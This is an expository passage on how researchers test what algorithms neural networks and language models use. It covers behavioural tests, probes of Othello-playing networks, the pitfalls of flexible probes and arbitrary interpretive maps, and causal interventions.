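Behaviour is often enough to show that a model lacks a rule. In the taxi-route and altered-protein studies, researchers showed this without examining the network's internals, by testing cases where the true rule and a likely shortcut give different answers. When there are few enough cases to test them all, behaviour can also show that a model always gives the right answer. It can sometimes provide clues about the method too. For instance, a network that was less certain about nearly opposite numbers would probably be using the Pizza method.

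If competing accounts of how a system gets its answers predict the same behaviour, choosing between them requires evidence from inside the system. This is usually the case for the claim that a system handles language as people do.

But examining a network's internals can mislead too. A list of Othello moves determines the board, so a powerful enough probe could itself learn to compute the board from the moves. It would then output the correct board even if the network had never computed it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises this concern about Li and colleagues' original probes.

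Interventions don't fully solve the problem. To test whether a network uses some algorithm, researchers choose a map from its internal numbers to the algorithm's steps, change the numbers, and check whether the output changes as it would under the algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, then under reasonable assumptions any network can be matched to any algorithm. Similarly, someone who can choose any codebook can decode any message into any other message of the same length.

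Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear maps, but they may then miss information that a network stores in another form. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. In the Othello work, Li and colleagues' linear probes missed the board because they were trained to identify black and white pieces. Their more flexible probes found it, but might have computed the board themselves instead of reading it from the network. Nanda and colleagues' result is more convincing because a linear probe found the board in the trained network but not in an untrained one, and simple edits based on the probe worked. Brain researchers also need to compare trained models with untrained ones, since untrained language models can appear to predict brain activity too.

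Futrell and Mahowald use causal interventions as well as behaviour to argue that language models represent the nested structure of sentences. This is the right sort of evidence for a claim about the models. To extend the claim to people, researchers would need to know which structures people use, and they can't edit a speaker's internal grammar to find out.
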